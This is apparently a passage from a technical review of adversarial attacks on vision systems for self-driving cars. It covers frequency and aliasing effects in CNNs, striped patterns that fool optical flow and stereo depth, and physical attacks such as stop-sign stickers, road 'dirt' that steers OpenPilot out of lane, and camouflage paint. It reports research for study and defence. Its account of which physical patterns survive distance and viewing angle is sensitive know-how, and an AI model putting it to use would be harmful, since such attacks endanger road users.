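Object detectors use fine detail too. Wang and colleagues tested one with a ResNet-50 backbone on 5,000 everyday photographs. Its mean average precision, a standard score that combines finding objects with naming them, was 35.6% on ordinary images, 27.5% on their low-frequency part and 10.7% on their high-frequency part. Removing fine detail unavoidably lowers the score somewhat, because small objects consist largely of fine detail. In 1,684 photographs, however, the detector did better on some objects without it, often for no reason a person could see. For those objects, the fine detail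 was apparently misleading the network even without an attacker.

If sensitivity to high frequencies were the main cause of the weakness, smoothing a network's filters should help a great deal. Wang and colleagues smoothed the first layer of a trained ResNet-18 by mixing each number in a filter with its neighbours. Under a PGD attack with a budget of about 8/255, accuracy rose only from 0.3% to 8.6%, while accuracy on ordinary images fell sharply, from 85.6% to 63.1%. However, they smoothed only one layer and did not train the network further to adapt to the change.

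### False patterns from shrinking the image

The networks also change frequencies themselves when they shrink their maps. Suppose a grey surface with a brightness of 120 carries faint one-pixel stripes:

```
Original                 130 110 130 110 130 110 130 110
Every second pixel       130     130     130     130
Shifted by one pixel     110     110     110     110
Blurred, then every
second pixel             120     120     120     120
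```

When one-pixel stripes alternate between brightness levels of 130 and 110, keeping every second pixel can turn them into a plain surface at 130, which is 10 levels too bright. If the camera moves by one pixel, the same stripes produce a plain surface at 110, which is 10 levels too dark. This is called aliasing, and the standard remedy is to blur the pattern before discarding pixels, which gives the correct average of 120.

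CNNs often omit the blur before downsampling. *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (2019) gives an example for max-pooling, which keeps the largest value in each block, here a block of two. The row 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 becomes 0, 1, 0, 1. Shifted by one pixel, the row is 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0 and becomes 1, 1, 1, 1, so the stripes disappear. *Frequency Pooling* (2021) notes that average pooling causes less aliasing than max-pooling or filters that skip positions.

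Aliasing can make a faint texture more harmful, because it moves a fine pattern into the coarse frequencies that later layers use to classify large areas. In the earlier example, the filter (−1, 2, −1) and rectification turned one-pixel stripes into 4ε, 0, 4ε, 0. Max-pooling turns that into 4ε everywhere, so later layers cannot distinguish the stripes from a real property of the whole surface that would make this filter output 4ε.

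In this example, blurring before shrinking would halve the false signal, to 2ε everywhere. The rest would remain because rectification has already turned the fine stripes into a steady average, which even ideal downsampling would preserve.

Experiments on shifted images support the same conclusion. *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (2018) tested networks that blur their feature maps before shrinking them. For images unlike the training photographs, shifting the image by one pixel still had up to a 20% chance of changing the predicted label. The paper attributes the limited improvement to nonlinear steps such as rectification, which can create new high frequencies after the blur.

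Earlier work found that CNNs with more aliasing tend to be easier to attack. That is only a correlation, so Grabinski, Jung and colleagues (2022), in *FrequencyLowCut Pooling*, changed the downsampling itself to remove high frequencies before shrinking the feature map. Combined with training on images attacked by the fast gradient sign method, this change substantially improved resistance to attack. It also prevented a known failure of such training, in which a network suddenly loses its resistance to stronger attacks.

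Grabinski and Keuper (2023) found in *Fix your downsampling ASAP!* that this method still leaves artefacts because it cuts off frequencies too sharply. Their corrected version made networks more resistant to attacks and common image corruptions without special training, and accuracy on ordinary images was similar or better.

Cleaner downsampling appears to reduce the weakness, but reduced aliasing may not be the only reason. Removing high frequencies before shrinking a feature map prevents false patterns, but it also discards fine detail that an attacker could have used directly. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to compare these networks with ones that discard the same detail but still alias.

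### Is it really a high-frequency weakness?

Small filters, the usefulness of fine detail and aliasing are all reasons to expect the most damaging patterns to be high-frequency, and many researchers have described adversarial perturbations as high-frequency noise. The survey *It Is All About Data* (2023) cites a finding that high frequencies dominate successful universal perturbations. But Tsuzuku and Sato analysed the universal perturbations of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues for six networks and concluded that these perturbations exploit a sensitivity to low and middle frequencies.

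Part of the disagreement is about what counts as "high" frequency. When Yin and colleagues attacked an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with PGD, the perturbations' energy was spread about evenly over all frequencies. A larger share of it was at high frequencies than in a natural photograph, whose energy is mostly at low frequencies, but it wasn't concentrated there.

They also added one wave at a time to test images, as Tsuzuku and Sato did, and found that ordinary networks were highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. Their published map for ImageNet stops at 31 cycles across the picture, or one cycle every seven pixels, so it shows that fairly coarse waves can do damage but not how the finest ones compare.

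Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021), in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, argue that the most damaging frequencies depend on the dataset. They restricted PGD attacks to chosen frequencies and measured how often each succeeded against a ResNet-18. High-frequency attacks worked best on CIFAR-10, while networks for ImageNet and its reduced version, TinyImageNet, were most vulnerable at low to middle frequencies.

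The difference between datasets remained when Maiya and colleagues shrank the larger images and trained new networks on them. They were testing whether image size explained the difference. A CIFAR-10 image is only 32 pixels wide, so its finest wave has 16 cycles across the picture, which would be a coarse wave in an ImageNet photograph 224 pixels wide. The difference also remained when they used a VGG-16 instead of a ResNet-18.

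They then trained networks with part of the frequency range missing. Dropping 90% of the lowest quarter of frequencies reduced accuracy by about 2% on CIFAR-10, 10% on TinyImageNet and 35% on ImageNet. The networks were thus most vulnerable at roughly the frequencies most useful for their task, as the account based on non-robust features would predict.

Krishnamachari and colleagues confirmed the pattern with a different method, splitting a network's gradient into frequencies. Sensitivity peaked at high frequencies for CIFAR-10, at middle frequencies for ImageNet, and at low frequencies for SVHN, a collection of house numbers cropped from street photographs. The frequencies of perturbations made for a network closely matched that network's sensitivity. When a training penalty moved the sensitivity to the middle frequencies, the perturbations moved there too.

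This last result is the strongest evidence on why damaging patterns look the way they do, because the researchers changed the cause and observed the effect. However, the method partly guarantees the result, since PGD uses the gradient to choose its perturbation. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) likewise concludes that the frequencies of a perturbation depend on the dataset and the network.

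The architecture and dataset explanations can both be right, because the studies tested different factors. Caro and colleagues compared architectures trained on the same images and found that small shared filters lead to finer perturbation patterns. Maiya and colleagues compared datasets using similar architectures. Caro and colleagues also found no difference between architectures on MNIST, where high frequencies carry no useful information, so small filters seem to matter only if there is useful fine detail to learn.

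A "middle" frequency can still look like fine texture. Under Krishnamachari and colleagues' definition, the middle band of a 224-pixel image covers waves that repeat about every three to six pixels. The edge filter (−1, 0, 1) responds most to waves that repeat every four pixels and not at all to one-pixel stripes. A network with many such filters could therefore be most sensitive to middle frequencies, but no one appears to have tested whether this explains the ImageNet results.

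### Filtering out the fine detail

Attacks on a CNN don't seem to depend only on fine patterns, so blurring the camera image may not stop them. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* by attacking CIFAR-10 images and then removing high frequencies to various degrees. When only the lowest frequencies were left, four CNNs were about equally accurate on attacked and ordinary images. As the researchers kept more detail, accuracy on the attacked images rose to a peak of around 40% and then fell to zero, while accuracy on ordinary images kept rising.

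Attacks on these CNNs therefore did most of their damage through middle and high frequencies. The transformers in the study were also vulnerable at low frequencies. Chen and colleagues are too optimistic in concluding that simply filtering out middle and high frequencies can effectively reduce the weakness, because 40% is a poor score on a ten-class task and the attacker didn't know about the filter. Yin and colleagues expect an attacker who searches among the remaining frequencies to succeed easily, since ordinary networks are also sensitive to fairly coarse waves.

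Training can also make a network vulnerable to different kinds of perturbation. After Yin and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on attacked images, new perturbations against it were concentrated at low frequencies. Artificial fog also mostly changes low frequencies, and the network's accuracy on foggy images was 73%, compared with 90% for an ordinary network. A car whose network became less sensitive to fine stripes but less accurate in fog would not necessarily be safer.

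None of these studies measured the frequency sensitivity of a network trained on street scenes. The house-number result suggests that a sign classifier may not be most sensitive to fine patterns, because digits on a plain background resemble a speed-limit sign more than a photograph of a dog. A road segmenter, which depends more on surface texture, could be sensitive to quite different frequencies. The cameras and software also matter, because shrinking a wide camera frame before it reaches the network either removes the finest patterns or, without enough blur, turns them into false coarse ones.

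## How do repeating patterns mislead motion and distance estimates?

A network that identifies a sign or labels the road works from one image, but optical flow and stereo depth need two. Optical flow estimates motion from successive frames of one camera, and stereo estimates distance from simultaneous frames of two cameras mounted side by side. Both tasks require finding the point in the second image that shows the same spot as a given point in the first. In a repeating pattern, several points look like the correct match, so plain stripes can cause large errors even if nobody has tuned them to a particular network.

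### Stripes seen through a small window

Here is one row of pixels across some vertical stripes, in two successive frames:

```
Frame 1    40  40 140 140  40  40 140 140  40  40 140 140
Frame 2   140  40  40 140 140  40  40 140 140  40  40 140
```

If vertical stripes repeat every four pixels, a shift of one pixel to the right produces the same pixel values as a shift of five to the right or three to the left. Movement up or down can't be detected either, because each stripe looks the same along its whole length. This is called the aperture problem. A small window onto a pattern may not contain enough information to determine its motion, but a wider window that includes the end of a stripe or the edge of the object usually does.

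Stereo matching is a simpler search, because calibration aligns the two images so that matching points lie on the same row. *DepthVanish* (2025) describes the search as choosing, for each pixel $x$, the sideways shift $d$ with the lowest matching cost:

$$d^*(x) = \arg\min_{d} C(x, d)$$

Here $C$ measures how much pixel $x$ in the left image differs from pixel $x-d$ in the right one. If a pattern repeats every $s$ pixels, then

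$$C(x,d) \approx C(x,d+ns)$$

for every whole number $n$, and the search has several minima to choose from.

### A match one repeat off

Engineers call the shift $d$ the disparity. It gives the distance $Z$ through

$$Z = \frac{fB}{d}$$

where $f$ is the camera's focal length in pixels and $B$ is the baseline, the distance between the two cameras. Suppose $f$ is 1,000 pixels, $B$ is 12 centimetres and the back of a truck is 12 metres away. The disparity is then 1,000 × 0.12 / 12, or 10 pixels. If the truck has vertical stripes that repeat every 4 pixels in the image, which is 4.8 centimetres on the truck itself, these shifts all match:

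| Match | Disparity | Computed distance |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 10 pixels | 12 m |
| One repeat too many | 14 pixels | 8.6 m |
| One repeat too few | 6 pixels | 20 m |
| Two repeats too few | 2 pixels | 60 m |

The error grows with distance. On a flat surface facing the cameras, a pattern that repeats every $p$ metres gives a false distance of

$$Z' = Z\,\frac{B}{B \pm p}$$

for a match one repeat off. With these stripes, the truck would appear at either 0.71 or 1.67 times its true distance, wherever it was.

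Repeating stripes can match at several shifts, and the pixel grid can favour a wrong one. Suppose the true disparity is 10.5 pixels and the stripes repeat every 4.5 pixels. A search in whole pixels tries 10 and 11, which are both half a pixel out, while shifts of 6 and 15 line the stripes up exactly. Many matching programs then refine the answer to a fraction of a pixel, but typically only around the shift they have already chosen.

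### A small patch that disturbs half the image

In *Attacking Optical Flow* (2019), Ranjan, Janai and colleagues carried out the first patch attack on optical flow networks. They pasted a small circular patch at the same place in both frames, as if it were stuck to the car's windscreen, and adjusted its pattern to reverse the direction of the motion the network estimated. They used about 32,000 frames from KITTI, a collection of street recordings made from a car. The frames needed no labels because the network's output on the clean frames served as the reference.

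Motion estimates are usually scored by end-point error, the average distance in pixels between the estimated and true motion. FlowNetC, an early optical flow CNN, had an error of 14.6 pixels without a patch, 29.1 with a patch covering 0.1% of the image and 82.4 with one covering 2.1%. The error of PWC-Net, which estimates motion coarsely and then refines it, rose only from 11.0 to 11.9 with the 2.1% patch. Most of FlowNetC's extra error lay outside the patch, and a patch covering about 0.5% of the image could disturb motion estimates across up to half of it. A printed patch also disrupted FlowNetC in real scenes, whether or not the camera was moving, and the effect vanished when a person covered the patch.

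Ranjan and colleagues suspected that the vulnerability came from the encoder-decoder design, in which a network shrinks its maps and then enlarges them again. Schrodi, Saikia and Brox (2021), in *Towards Understanding Adversarial Robustness of Optical Flow Networks*, found a counterexample in FlowNetS, which has the same general design. A patch covering 2.1% of the image raised its error only from 14.3 to 17.4 pixels, even at the worst position in each image. FlowNetS lacks FlowNetC's correlation layer, which searches for matching points by comparing the learned features at each position in one frame with those at many positions in the other.

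They also found a mistake in the earlier experiments, which had scaled the brightness values differently from how they were scaled when the networks were trained. With the correct scaling, FlowNetC's worst-case error under a 2.1% patch fell from 94.5 to 52.7 pixels, which is still very large. FlowNet2's fell from 27.6 to 12.4, so most of its apparent weakness came from the mistake.

### Following the damage through the network

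To find where the damage arises, Schrodi and colleagues first ran FlowNetC with a patch of random noise and saved its feature maps. They then put an adversarial patch in the same place, which gave an average error of 26.0 pixels, and replaced the network's feature maps with the saved ones at one stage at a time.

Substituting the output of the correlation layer reduced the error to 12.7 pixels. Substituting the features that enter the layer reduced it to 11.3 pixels, as expected, since the correlations depend on them. Substituting the features on the FlowNetC path that bypasses the layer left the error at 28.4 pixels. The damage therefore passes through the correlation layer.

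This test shows where in the network the damage occurs, but not which property of the patch causes it. The optimised patches contained many similar parts, so Schrodi and colleagues hand-drew a patch consisting of a disc of fine, vertical, black and white stripes. The table gives the error in pixels for patches covering 2.1% of the image, placed at the worst position. "FlowNetC, repaired" is a modified version described below.

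| Network | No patch | Optimised patch | Hand-drawn stripes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlowNetC | 11.5 | 52.7 | 46.1 |
| FlowNetS | 14.3 | 17.4 | 20.1 |
| FlowNet2 | 10.1 | 12.4 | 21.6 |
| PWC-Net | 12.6 | 18.1 | 16.9 |
| RAFT | 5.9 | 8.5 | 8.7 |
| FlowNetC, repaired | 10.0 | 12.5 | 13.1 |

The stripes did nearly as much damage to FlowNetC as the optimised patch, though no one had tuned them to the network, and they did more damage to FlowNet2. Thicker stripes and lower contrast weakened the effect, and so did turning the stripes away from the horizontal or vertical. At a typical position instead of the worst one, the stripes still doubled FlowNetC's error, to 23.4 pixels, but barely affected most of the other networks. (None of these networks had trained on KITTI, which partly explains why their errors are high even without a patch.)

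### Widening the window

PWC-Net and RAFT also have correlation layers, so that layer alone can't explain FlowNetC's weakness. Schrodi and colleagues attribute the difference to the receptive field before the correlation layer, which is 31 pixels wide in FlowNetC, 106 in RAFT and 631 in PWC-Net. A 31-pixel window inside a patch 102 pixels wide may contain only stripes. Many shifts then produce a strong match, and later layers spread the resulting errors into the surrounding area.

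They repaired FlowNetC by adding layers before the correlation layer, which widened its receptive field to 103 pixels. They also adopted RAFT's training method, so the improvement in the table has two possible causes. But when they compared versions with receptive fields between 19 and 103 pixels, the wider ones generally had lower worst-case errors. Spacing the filters' pixels further apart instead of adding layers also reduced the harm from the patch, but at the widest spacing the error on ordinary images rose to 18.8 pixels.

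In the reverse experiment, replacing RAFT's early layers with FlowNetC's raised its worst-case error under the stripes only from 8.7 to 10.5 pixels. Also removing a separate part of RAFT, which extracts features from the first frame to guide the later steps, raised the error to 19.1 pixels. A narrow window therefore makes a network vulnerable, but later stages can compensate for much of that vulnerability if they have another source of information about the scene.

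A wider receptive field doesn't protect against faint changes to the whole image. By changing each pixel by about 2% of the brightness range, Schrodi and colleagues could make an optical flow network output almost any motion they chose, including a motion field shaped like the number 42. Such an attack needs access to both the network and the camera frames. Universal perturbations of the same strength, which don't need access to the frames, didn't severely damage the network's motion estimates. In ordinary classifiers, however, universal perturbations change most of the labels.

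### The same stripes in front of stereo cameras

Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026), in *Illusion of Depth*, used simple repeating patterns to control the distance that stereo cameras report. They trace the weakness to pixel sampling and calibration, and it affected every kind of system they tested:

- two standard matching algorithms that involve no neural network, block matching (BM) and semi-global block matching (SGBM)
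- three deep networks, PSMNet, MoCha-Stereo and UniMatch
- a system that combines stereo with lidar
- two commercial cameras, the ZED2 and the Intel RealSense D435.

With the ZED2, an attacker could make an obstacle appear up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer. In a driving test, half a second of the attack was enough to trigger emergency braking. *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (University of Florida, 2026) describes a driving scenario in which the researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, making part of it seem closer than it was. Sara Rampazzi, who led the work, points out that a striped fence or other regularly spaced objects can have the same effect without an attacker.

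BM and SGBM have no learned features, so their errors can't come from a preference for texture or a fragile pattern in the training data. Some of the weakness must come from matching itself, and a network that matches views can inherit it. But an ambiguous pattern doesn't have to produce a large error. Ranjan and colleagues found that a patch optimised against two networks barely affected two classical flow methods. LDOF's error went from 9.20 to 9.17 pixels, and EpicFlow's from 4.52 to 4.66. Both may have done well partly because the patch wasn't designed to fool them.

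Not every repeated pattern fools a stereo network. In one *DepthVanish* experiment, a patch with a simple repeated pattern was 7 metres away, and the network estimated 7.1 metres. The paper concludes that repetition over the whole image can work where simple repetition inside a patch does not, and it optimises the intervals in the pattern instead. This seems to conflict with the University of Florida's report that a small, well-placed pattern can be enough. The difference could come from the pattern's spacing, its position, the choice of network, or how much of the patch's surroundings the network takes into account.

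Stripe direction should also matter, because stereo systems with side-by-side cameras search for matches along rows. Vertical stripes produce a few separate false matches, while a row that runs along a horizontal stripe has uniform brightness and gives the search nothing to match. *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) reports that changing a pattern's orientation alone can noticeably change an attack's strength. It also suggests that random-looking textures work differently from stripes, by overactivating a CNN's early layers, which makes the matching costs noisy.

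Bhupathiraju and colleagues found existing defences ineffective and developed one that uses similarity scores to detect and suppress false depths. For classical algorithms, the University of Florida describes the defence as a software change that recognises repeated patterns and prevents the program from choosing a wrong match. For deep networks, the researchers modified the models instead of training them on more striped images. Even when the software recognises the ambiguity, the car still needs the distance from another sensor or from earlier frames if nothing in view distinguishes the candidate matches.

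### A car painted to match its background

Stereo networks can also fail on patterns more complex than stripes. Zhao, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale*, optimised a camouflage texture for the whole surface of a car so that a stereo network would give the car the same depth as the scene behind it. They rendered the painted car separately for the left and right cameras to account for the difference in viewpoint. Two earlier attacks on stereo networks had ignored this difference by assuming that a flat patch only shifts sideways between the two images.

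In the CARLA simulator, five stereo networks placed 57–79% of the car at a clearly different depth from its surroundings when it had ordinary paint, but only 6–8% when it had the camouflage. Random noise painted on the car made almost no difference, so a busy surface is not enough to cause the error. When the networks were connected to the Apollo driving software, 62–76% of runs with the camouflage ended in a collision, compared with none with ordinary paint.

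They also applied the texture to a 1:30 scale model and took 300 pairs of photographs with two phones. At midday, the share of the model that stood out from its background fell from 48% to 9%. A scale model is weaker evidence than a full-sized car, but the result shows that the texture can still work after being printed and photographed.

It is unclear how much this attack relies on ambiguous matches. The optimisation discouraged fine detail to keep the texture smooth and printable, so the texture is probably not just fine stripes. Learned features seem to matter too. A texture made for PSMNet worked almost as well on GA-Net, a network with a similar structure, leaving 9% of the car distinct. It was somewhat less effective on RAFT-Stereo, which refines its estimate in repeated steps, leaving 13% of the car distinct, compared with 79% with ordinary paint.

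### Distance from a single image

A network that estimates depth from one image has no second view to match. A small car nearby can look the same as a large car farther away, so the image alone does not determine the scale of the scene. The network has to infer distance from cues it learned in training, which could include an object's usual size, its position on the road, perspective lines and the way surface texture becomes finer with distance. *On the Importance of Stereo for Accurate Depth Estimation* (2018) argues that this limit is fundamental because stereo has information that a single-camera method will never have.

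To mislead monocular depth estimation, a pattern has to imitate or destroy a depth cue rather than create a false match. In *Projection-based Adversarial Attack using Physics-in-the-Loop Optimization for Monocular Depth Estimation*, Kusakabe, Hirose and colleagues (2025) projected patterns of light onto an object. They tested each candidate pattern in the real scene instead of a simulation, so the search accounted for the equipment and for disturbances in the scene. An evolutionary algorithm used the results to choose new candidates. The final patterns made parts of the object disappear from the estimated depth of the scene.

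Ordinary pictures can also mislead these networks. *Stereo Anywhere* (2024) includes 26 scenes with flat patterns that look like holes in a wall or floor, or like transparent surfaces with something behind them. These illusions easily fool single-camera methods. Stereo geometry can in principle reveal that the surface is flat if the pattern has enough distinct detail to match. The paper combines the two kinds of estimate because a single-camera network may in turn help where stereo matching fails, such as on a blank wall.

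Combining stereo and single-camera estimates does not entirely remove the problem. *3D Visual Illusion Depth Estimation* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) collected almost 3,000 scenes and 200,000 images of 3D visual illusions, and found that they caused errors in leading single-camera, stereo and multi-view methods. The paper's system uses a vision-language model, which interprets images and text together, to assess which of the two estimates is more reliable. It did better than the other methods on these illusions, but because it selects between two estimates, it still needs at least one of them to be right.

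## Do texture attacks still work when printed or painted on real objects?

Some texture attacks still work on real objects, as the stripes and the painted scale model that misled stereo networks did. But the patterns that work look quite different from the faint noise of digital attacks. A digital perturbation reaches the network exactly as the attacker computed it, whereas the printer, daylight, the lens, the sensor and the software that compresses and shrinks the frame all change a physical pattern before it reaches the network.

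### What reaches the camera

*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) lists the main obstacles to attacking real objects. Distance and viewing angle change as a car approaches, and light and weather also vary. An attacker can alter a sign but not its background. Printers can't produce every colour and make small errors in the ones they can. Very faint changes may not register on the camera's sensor.

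Distance alone rules out most fine patterns. An object of width $w$ at distance $Z$ spans

$$\text{pixels} = \frac{f\,w}{Z}$$

where $f$ is the camera's focal length in pixels. With a focal length of 2,000 pixels:

| Width on the object | At 10 m | At 20 m | At 50 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cm stripe | 2 pixels | 1 pixel | 0.4 pixels |
| 5 cm stripe | 10 pixels | 5 pixels | 2 pixels |
| 76 cm stop sign | 152 pixels | 76 pixels | 30 pixels |

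A stripe must be at least one pixel wide in the image to show up properly. At 50 metres, each pixel covers two and a half of the 1 cm stripes and averages them. If the stripes alternate between brightness levels of 110 and 130, the pixels come out between 118 and 122. This averaging removes four-fifths of the contrast, and lens blur removes more. To work at that distance, the pattern needs stripes several centimetres wide, or wider still if the software shrinks the frame before the network processes it.

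Patterns on the road lose even more detail, because the camera views the surface at a shallow angle. For a camera at height $h$, a short length $l$ along the road spans about $fhl/Z^2$ pixels. If the camera is 1.2 metres above the road, 1 cm along the road covers 0.24 pixels at 10 metres and 0.01 pixels at 50 metres.

Image compression also removes faint, fine detail, which is largely how it saves space. Physical patterns therefore have to be coarser and stronger than digital ones.

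### Why averaging over many views helps

Researchers deal with changing views by optimising one pattern for many of them at once. If $t$ is a randomly chosen view, with its own distance, angle and lighting, they look for the pattern δ that minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{t}\big[J\big(f(t(x+\delta)),\,y^*\big)\big]$$

where $J$ measures how far the network's output is from the wrong answer $y^*$ that the attacker wants.

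Suppose a pattern has to shift a network's score by 3 to change its answer. Pattern A shifts the score by 12 from one viewpoint and by nothing from four others. Pattern B shifts it by 4 from all five. An attacker who optimises for the first viewpoint alone will choose A, which fails everywhere else. Averaged over the five, A scores 2.4 and B scores 4, so B wins. (If A's single shift were 25, it would have the better average, but $J$ levels off once the network is confident in the wrong answer, which limits the reward for a huge effect from one viewpoint.)

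Fine detail tends to work only from a narrow range of viewpoints, because it vanishes at a distance and falls on different pixels whenever the camera moves. Large, high-contrast shapes are more likely to keep working as the distance and angle change. However, they are less effective than fine detail seen from its best viewpoint, and making up the difference usually takes a more visible change.

*Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) recounts an early dispute over whether these attacks work in the real world. Kurakin and colleagues showed in 2016 that they could, using images they had printed and photographed. Lu and colleagues replied in 2017 that such attacks would not easily survive realistic changes of view. Two other groups soon built attacks that survived them, including the group behind the best-known attack on a road sign.

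### Stickers on a stop sign

Eykholt and colleagues optimised a set of black and white stickers to make a network classify a stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit sign. They photographed a real sign from 15 positions, between 1.5 and 12 metres away and up to 60 degrees to the side. The network classified it as the speed limit sign in all 15 photographs, though in some the margin was small. At 1.5 metres and 45 degrees, it assigned 37% confidence to the speed limit and 31% to "stop".

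The researchers then drove towards the sign at up to 20 mph with a phone filming from the car. The network misread it as the speed limit sign in 84.8% of the sampled frames, but read a clean sign correctly. Stickers made for a second network, which was trained mostly on German signs, fooled it in 80% of the still photographs and 87.5% of the frames from the moving car. Other designs were less effective, such as graffiti-style stickers that spelled out words, which had a 67% success rate in the stationary test.

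The networks were small by today's standards. The first had three convolutional layers and distinguished 17 kinds of sign. More importantly, the researchers cropped the sign out of each image by hand, which a car's software has to do itself. With rougher, partly random crops, the first network gave the intended wrong answer in 70% of cases and the second in 60%, though at least 90% of answers were wrong. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) objected that these stickers did not fool networks that also have to find the sign. Eykholt and colleagues answered that an improved version of their method did fool such networks.

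Like other stickers, these change local shape as well as texture. *Adversarial Universal Stickers* (2025) used only one or two plain black or white stickers, placed at the same coordinates on every sign. When added digitally to Street View images of real signs, they made the small 17-sign network give wrong answers with up to 90% confidence. If a blank rectangle is enough to cause errors, part of the original result may reflect how easily this network fails when something covers part of the sign.

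Later attacks often use an unrelated picture that networks recognize as a sign. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, for example, generates pictures that resemble logos or graffiti. They succeeded 83.3% of the time on average in physical tests across distances, angles, lighting and sign types, and also fooled the sign recognition of two commercial car brands. The image generator needed fewer rounds of averaging over views than methods that adjust single pixels, which may be because its pictures already consist mainly of coarse shapes.

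### Dirt on the road

*Dirty Road Can Attack* (Sato, Shen and colleagues, 2020) describes the attack that best fits the definition of a texture perturbation. It targets lane centring, the driver-assistance feature that steers a car along the middle of its lane, using grey patterns that look like dirt on a road repair patch. The patterns leave the painted lane lines unchanged and stay darker than them, so the lane looks the same to a person. In the default version, the average change to the road surface was about 3% of the brightness range, close to the usual limit for digital attacks, though the largest changes reached 20%.

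The researchers targeted OpenPilot, open-source software that adds lane centring to ordinary cars. Its steering limits make it hard to attack, because an error in one camera frame can move the car sideways by only about 0.3 millimetres at 45 mph. The pattern therefore has to keep working over many frames while the car drifts and its view of the patch changes. To achieve this, the researchers predicted how the car would move in response to the pattern and optimised the pattern for the views along that path.

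They digitally inserted the patches into 40 clips of real driving, once to make the car drift left and once to make it drift right, and calculated where the car would go. They counted an attack as successful if the car left its lane within 2.5 seconds, a common estimate of a driver's reaction time. At full size, 5.4 metres wide and 24 to 36 metres long, the patches succeeded in at least 97.5% of the 80 scenarios and took about 0.9 seconds on average to move the car out of its lane. The next table compares three kinds of pattern over areas of different length.

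| Length of altered road | Dirt pattern, car's path predicted | Dirt pattern, averaged over random views of one frame | Plain white lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 m | 66% | 0% | 3% |
| 18 m | 83% | 9% | 14% |
| 24 m | 91% | 21% | 31% |
| 36 m | 100% | 50% | 54% |

Averaging over random views did no better than drawing false lane lines. Averaging evidently helps only if the simulated views resemble the camera's real views, and here the attack itself changes those. The table also shows that covering 12 metres of road was not always enough, since even the best pattern failed in a third of the scenarios at that length.

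Sato and colleagues never put a patch on a real road, for legal and safety reasons, so their evidence comes from separate tests with a scale model, a simulator and a real car. They printed a road and a patch at 1:12 scale and filmed them with OpenPilot's own camera. The system's steering output was 24.5 degrees to the left with the patch, compared with 0.9 degrees to the right without it. With the patch, the angle stayed between 20 and 24 degrees under 12 lighting conditions, from the equivalent of sunset to an overcast midday. In a driving simulator, a 70-metre patch caused a collision from all 18 starting positions. In a real Toyota Camry, the researchers fed the lane errors recorded in the simulator directly into the software, and the car hit cardboard obstacles in all ten runs. The Camry test shows what happens once lane detection has failed, but not whether a printed patch would make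 it fail at full scale.

Applying JPEG compression, median blur or added noise to the camera images did not offer much protection. When these were mild enough for OpenPilot to keep its lane without an attack, the patches still worked at least 99% of the time.

### Paint on a whole vehicle

A camouflage pattern on a car has to work from all around the vehicle, whereas a sign shows the camera only one flat face. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) traces car camouflage to an early method that searched for patterns in a simulator and produced mosaic-like paint. Researchers still do most of this work in simulation. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025), for instance, tests its patterns in CARLA from eight camera elevations and every two degrees around the car, or 1,440 directions, and then prints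 them on 1:24 scale models.

Fang, Gong and colleagues (2026) edit photographs of real scenes instead in *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing*. Their generator repaints a vehicle in the style of its surroundings, or of something typical of the scene, such as grass in the countryside. They report AP50, a detection score from 0 to 100 that counts a box as correct if it overlaps the true one by at least half. On everyday photographs, the score of a standard CNN detector fell from 85.6 to between 15 and 17. Visibly repainting the whole surface was far more effective than older methods that added faint noise or a patch to the vehicle, which only lowered the score to between 72 and 78.

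Pictures made for the first detector also worked against YOLOv8, a widely used detector, cutting its score from 90.7 to 39.0. But each picture has its own camouflage, made for a single viewpoint, so the scores don't measure how well one coat of paint would work on a moving car. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't model the vehicle's three-dimensional form. For a physical test, they projected the patterns onto 3D-printed models and photographed them with a phone. The detector's confidence clearly dropped, though projecting light onto a small model is quite different from painting a truck.

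### A fixed pattern that seems to move

In all these attacks, a changing viewpoint is an obstacle. *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (Ju, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses it to create false motion. As a car overtakes another vehicle, its camera sees any pattern on that vehicle's bodywork from a changing angle. The paper optimised a fixed pattern so that the detector would place the vehicle slightly further to one side in each successive frame. Tracking software can mistake this steady shift for the vehicle cutting in, and the car may brake hard or give up overtaking.

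The researchers rendered the patterns into frames from nuScenes, a dataset of real driving, and ran three detectors and two versions of the driving software that runs after detection. Across the two largest groups of scenes, the vehicle's apparent position was off by an average of 12, 29 and 52 centimetres in three successive frames. The car braked hard in 55% of cases with one version of the software and 62% with the other. For these figures, the researchers tested each pattern only on scenes they had not used to make it.

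The success rate of up to 87.5% in the abstract deserves less weight because it comes from eight scenes with vans, and the researchers optimised the pattern on those same scenes. They had also selected all their scenes for large changes in viewing angle. Patterns barely transferred between detectors, with a shift of at most 13 centimetres in the third frame, so an attacker would need a close copy of the target network. The researchers did not test the patterns on physical objects.

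Even this attack has to tolerate small errors in the vehicle's position, angle and size, so Ju and colleagues varied these at random during optimisation and averaged over the variations. Without this step, the third-frame shift against one detector fell from 68 to 43 centimetres, and the rate of hard braking fell from 57.5% to 46.7% in one version of the software and from 65.0% to 48.3% in the other. The attack's success therefore depended only partly on averaging.

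### Steering from pixels

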